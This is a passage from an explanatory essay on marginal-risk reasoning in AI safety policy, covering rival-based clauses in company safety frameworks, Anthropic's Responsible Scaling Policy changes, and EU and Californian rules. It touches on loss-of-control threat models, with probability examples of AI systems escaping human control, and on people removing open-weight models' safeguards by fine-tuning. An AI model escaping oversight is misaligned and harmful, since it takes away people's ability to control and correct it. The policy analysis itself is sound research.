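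Epoch's four-month average is a cautious estimate of the lag, suited to someone who does not want to exaggerate the lead of closed models. A developer that relies on the argument to remove a safeguard should worry about understating that lead, because an open-weight model that has only plausibly caught up may still be worse at the dangerous task. The developer should wait until tests of that task show that the open-weight model performs as well as the closed one.

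Developers of open-weight models can also use closed models as their baseline, which may make the reasoning circular. Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, recommend less intensive checks for open releases that are well below the closed frontier. If an open-weight model scores 155 when the best closed model scores 159, the open model is weaker. But if the closed model has good safeguards, the open release may be the first time that anyone can use those abilities without restriction. The closed developer could then cite the release as a reason to remove its own safeguards.

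Kapoor and colleagues' third step should prevent this mistake, since a closed model's safeguards are among the defences that already exist. Tse and colleagues make some allowance for the problem. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers can't control how people use open-weight models after release.

### Accidents

The argument that safeguards do not matter when an open model can do the same depends on people switching to the open model when the first one refuses. This makes some sense for misuse, but in accidents the user is not trying to cause harm. Someone who gets good advice about their medication from one chatbot has no reason to switch to one that gives worse advice.

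Williams and colleagues expect harm from accidents to grow with the number of people who use risky models. Their examples include bad health advice and chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. Suppose a closed model with 10 million users gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each year with safeguards, and to one in 100,000 without them. Removing the safeguards would raise the number of people harmed each year from 10 to 100. An open-weight model with a million users and no safeguards might harm another 10, but the closed model's safeguards would still protect 90 people a year.

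Open-weight models also have their own accident risks. Tse and colleagues note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. If the developer later fixes a fault, the fix reaches existing copies only if the people running them install the new version.

### Loss of control

An AI system that escapes human control does not need a person to choose it for that purpose, so the existence of another dangerous model does not make it any safer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. Adding a second such model could double the risk. If the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one loss of control is

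1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

If one developer halves its model's risk from 1% to 0.5%, the total risk from both models falls by nearly half a percentage point, to about 1.5%, even though the other developer has done nothing.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the same point with an example of two careless biology laboratories, each with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. It argues that one laboratory's carelessness does not excuse the other's. It also objects that ten companies that each add a 1% risk in a month would together add about 10%.

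The essay acknowledges that adding the models' risks together can overstate the danger. AI developers use similar methods, so their models may fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, either both models escape or neither does, and the total risk stays at 1%. One developer's safeguards would then achieve little if the other model could cause the same disaster alone. But developers can't assume their models will fail together, because the models differ in training, tools and permissions.

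Large risks also don't simply add up across developers. A commenter on the essay imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe, and that system determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore less than 3 percentage points, even though almost nobody would accept the absolute risk.

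## Company policies and rules that take rivals' models as the standard

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe dangers and which safeguards they will use. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) take account of rivals' models. Under these six, one company's release of a model can lead another to weaken the safeguards it requires of itself.

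### What five companies allow

The clauses differ in which rivals count and what a company may do in response. The table shows OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and the other four frameworks as of October 2025.

| Company | Baseline | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any other frontier developer's model, open or closed | How strong the safeguards against a dangerous capability must be |
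| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security, open or closed | How well the company protects a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | Anything that could enable the same attack, which could include open and closed models | Whether a model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, with open-weight models named | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
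| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which might include open and closed models | Whether a model crosses a danger threshold |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. If another developer builds or releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can reduce its own safeguards against that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025).

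OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's promise to announce changes covers only reductions in its requirements, so outsiders might never learn how much a rival's model affected a decision that left those requirements in place.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September, but can still relax the security of a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

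Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define dangerous models partly by comparing them with what is already available. Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic attack would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people already have, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond existing tools such as internet search, but does not mention other AI models.

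A safeguard can disappear unnoticed more easily when the definition of a dangerous capability includes a comparison with rivals' models. Under OpenAI's clause, a model with a dangerous capability keeps its rating when a rival catches up, and OpenAI has to announce any reduction in safeguards. When the comparison is part of the definition, an open release can stop a closed model from counting as dangerous. In the earlier example of a novice attacker, a closed model raised the chance of success by 4 percentage points over a search engine, but by only 1 point over the best open-weight model. A company that set its threshold at 3 points would no longer rate the closed model dangerous after the open release, so it would have no reduction in safeguards to announce.

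### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

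Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the exception in a footnote. The main text gave a different impression, since it still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

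Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the less careful developers take the lead, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy applies the argument for the closed baseline to Anthropic's own safeguards.

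The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to underrate its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might have required it to add very costly safeguards or stop work.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, including classifiers and access controls, to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting threats. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make even a well-funded group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security good enough to resist theft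 by governments. The difference between the two is roughly the safety tax, or extra burden of making AI safe, that Anthropic is unwilling to commit to bearing alone.

### Reporting the whole risk

Anthropic must still report absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic must acknowledge this in the report, even if it adds little to the total risk from all developers' models.

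If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution to that risk is small, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must discuss the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, so presumably has a large say in whether the role counts as major.

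### When Anthropic promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy lists three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
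| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic would apply it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was a plausible cause. Appendix A does not require a delay before then.

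Past that point, the length of the delay would depend on the lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs eight months to make its case for safety, and stops considering its lead significant once it falls to one month. The commitment would end after four months, with half the work still to do. A shorter lead might not trigger the commitment, because a competitor would "soon" have a similar model. Between November 2025 and March 2026, closed developers' leads over one another averaged about 36 days by Epoch's scores.

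Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has a strong safety argument, so open-weight models could prevent it from applying. A developer whose users can remove the safeguards would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor published the weights of a highly capable model and could not make this argument, Anthropic would no longer have to match its closed rivals, even if all of them met the standard.

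Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause when the policy does not require it to. In November it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

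### Criticism and defence of the change

Williams and Freund worried most that, without the implied commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They did not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable but justified the release anyway.

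They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and California, New York and the EU had drawn on these frameworks in their laws. If the real problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund defended the policy by setting out the three choices they thought Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they preferred. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and its Risk Reports covered some models it used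 only internally. Their view of the policy went from rather negative to more positive as they studied it.

The new policy removed a real protection if Anthropic would have kept its old commitment and paused. If it would have used the exception instead, the main losses are public trust and the example to other companies. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. The six-week delay in November shows that Anthropic will hold back a model for a while, but stopping indefinitely while rivals overtake it would be a much greater sacrifice.

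### How standards can erode

Clauses about rivals can lower safety standards, according to Williams and colleagues. In a race to the bottom, one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards and its competitors weaken theirs to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. With open-weight models, this can happen even if the developer was careful, because other people can remove the safeguards it built in.

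Standards can also fall through many small, harmless-looking steps. Suppose a company will release any model that raises the risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases at the limit would raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule. At one release every 51 days, the average Cloutier and colleagues found for OpenAI and Anthropic, this would take about 17 months, or less if several companies took turns.

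Misjudging rivals' models would make both problems worse, and even a company's own models can be hard to assess. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

The law might discourage companies from lowering their safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of five asbestos mines where one man has worked. Exposure at any two mines is enough to make him ill, so each owner can say the man would have fallen ill even without working at their mine. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk, added a safeguard and then weakened it would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

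In the second half of 2026 the two leading companies were adding safeguards. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that August. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and expanded its monitoring, which took computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. But these measures were largely meant to stop OpenAI's own models from doing damage during research, a danger that a rival's unguarded model does not reduce. They are therefore weak evidence about what companies will do with safeguards against misuse once open-weight models catch up.

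### Staying more protective than the other developer

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer works best between closed companies. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its figure to 81% but no further. If the rival had made the same promise, it could not use OpenAI's cut as a reason to go below 80%, because it would be less protective than OpenAI. The two companies could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, although OpenAI would still have given up most of its advantage.

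OpenAI's promise to be more protective than its rival means very little if the rival's model is open-weight. Once someone removes that model's safeguards, it refuses nothing, so a closed model that stopped 1% of dangerous requests would be more protective. Preventing harm would therefore depend on OpenAI's other main condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase. To judge this, OpenAI would have to estimate how many misusers would switch to the open model. OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework, so the clause may change.

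### Measuring from a fixed date

A fixed baseline shows how small steps add up. Anthropic uses one for new chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a model could replace experts whom a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. An open-weight release in 2026 can't make a model look safer on this test. In the example of ten releases, a company that measured each one from the starting point would see the full 63%.

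But a fixed baseline is a poor measure of what one more release would change. Once a freely available model has crossed the threshold, every later model of similar ability crosses it too, even if it gives attackers nothing new. The baseline also leaves out improvements in defence since 2023, such as repaired software or better screening of DNA orders. It also gets harder to test against every year, because fewer people are still used to working with only the AI of 2023.

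A company can use both baselines, the fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous and the current one to estimate what a particular safeguard would prevent. Anthropic's policy comes close to this, because the company has to report absolute risk and separately justify any decision that relies on marginal risk.

### Outside review

The companies still make most of these judgements themselves. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Under version 3.4, it must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

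OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Amodei wants legislation to require something similar. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists outside audits and evaluators with "employee-like access" among his five proposed principles.

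A company's claim about marginal risk depends partly on another developer's model, so outside reviewers can't fully check it with access to that company alone. They can check the claim better if the company cites an open-weight model, which they can test themselves, than if it cites a closed rival.

### Open models in European and American rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, uses open-weight models as a baseline for security. Under Commitment 6, companies must protect their models' weights against theft and unauthorised release, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

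The exemption is easier to defend than a similar one for misuse safeguards would be. Thieves have little reason to steal a model if they can download a better one for free, but a fraudster who already uses a closed model may not bother to switch to an open one. The exemption is also stricter than Google DeepMind's clause, because the downloadable model has to be better, not just similar, and a closed rival with poor security doesn't count.

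It is hard to decide which model is inferior. If the ECI were the test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex would have been exempt as soon as Kimi K3's weights were published in July 2026. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, so a criminal might still have gained by stealing one of the other three. A careful company would claim the exemption only for a model that was inferior to an open-weight model in every dangerous capability.

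European rules are less clear on whether a company can relax safeguards on what users can do with a model because an open-weight model has none. Williams and colleagues concluded that the rules seem to permit comparison with open models for security, but found them ambiguous on other safety measures. A company that switched off its classifiers in Europe because of an open release would be taking a legal risk.

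In the United States, the main rules are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has no exemption for open-weight models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, so a smaller company that releases a powerful open-weight model has fewer obligations.

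The Act does not set a minimum level of safeguards, and a company could write a clause about rivals into its published framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its approach. In November, Amodei (2026) was still proposing principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

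California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a marginal-risk test. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website that gives the same dangerous instructions, but not an open-weight model that does.
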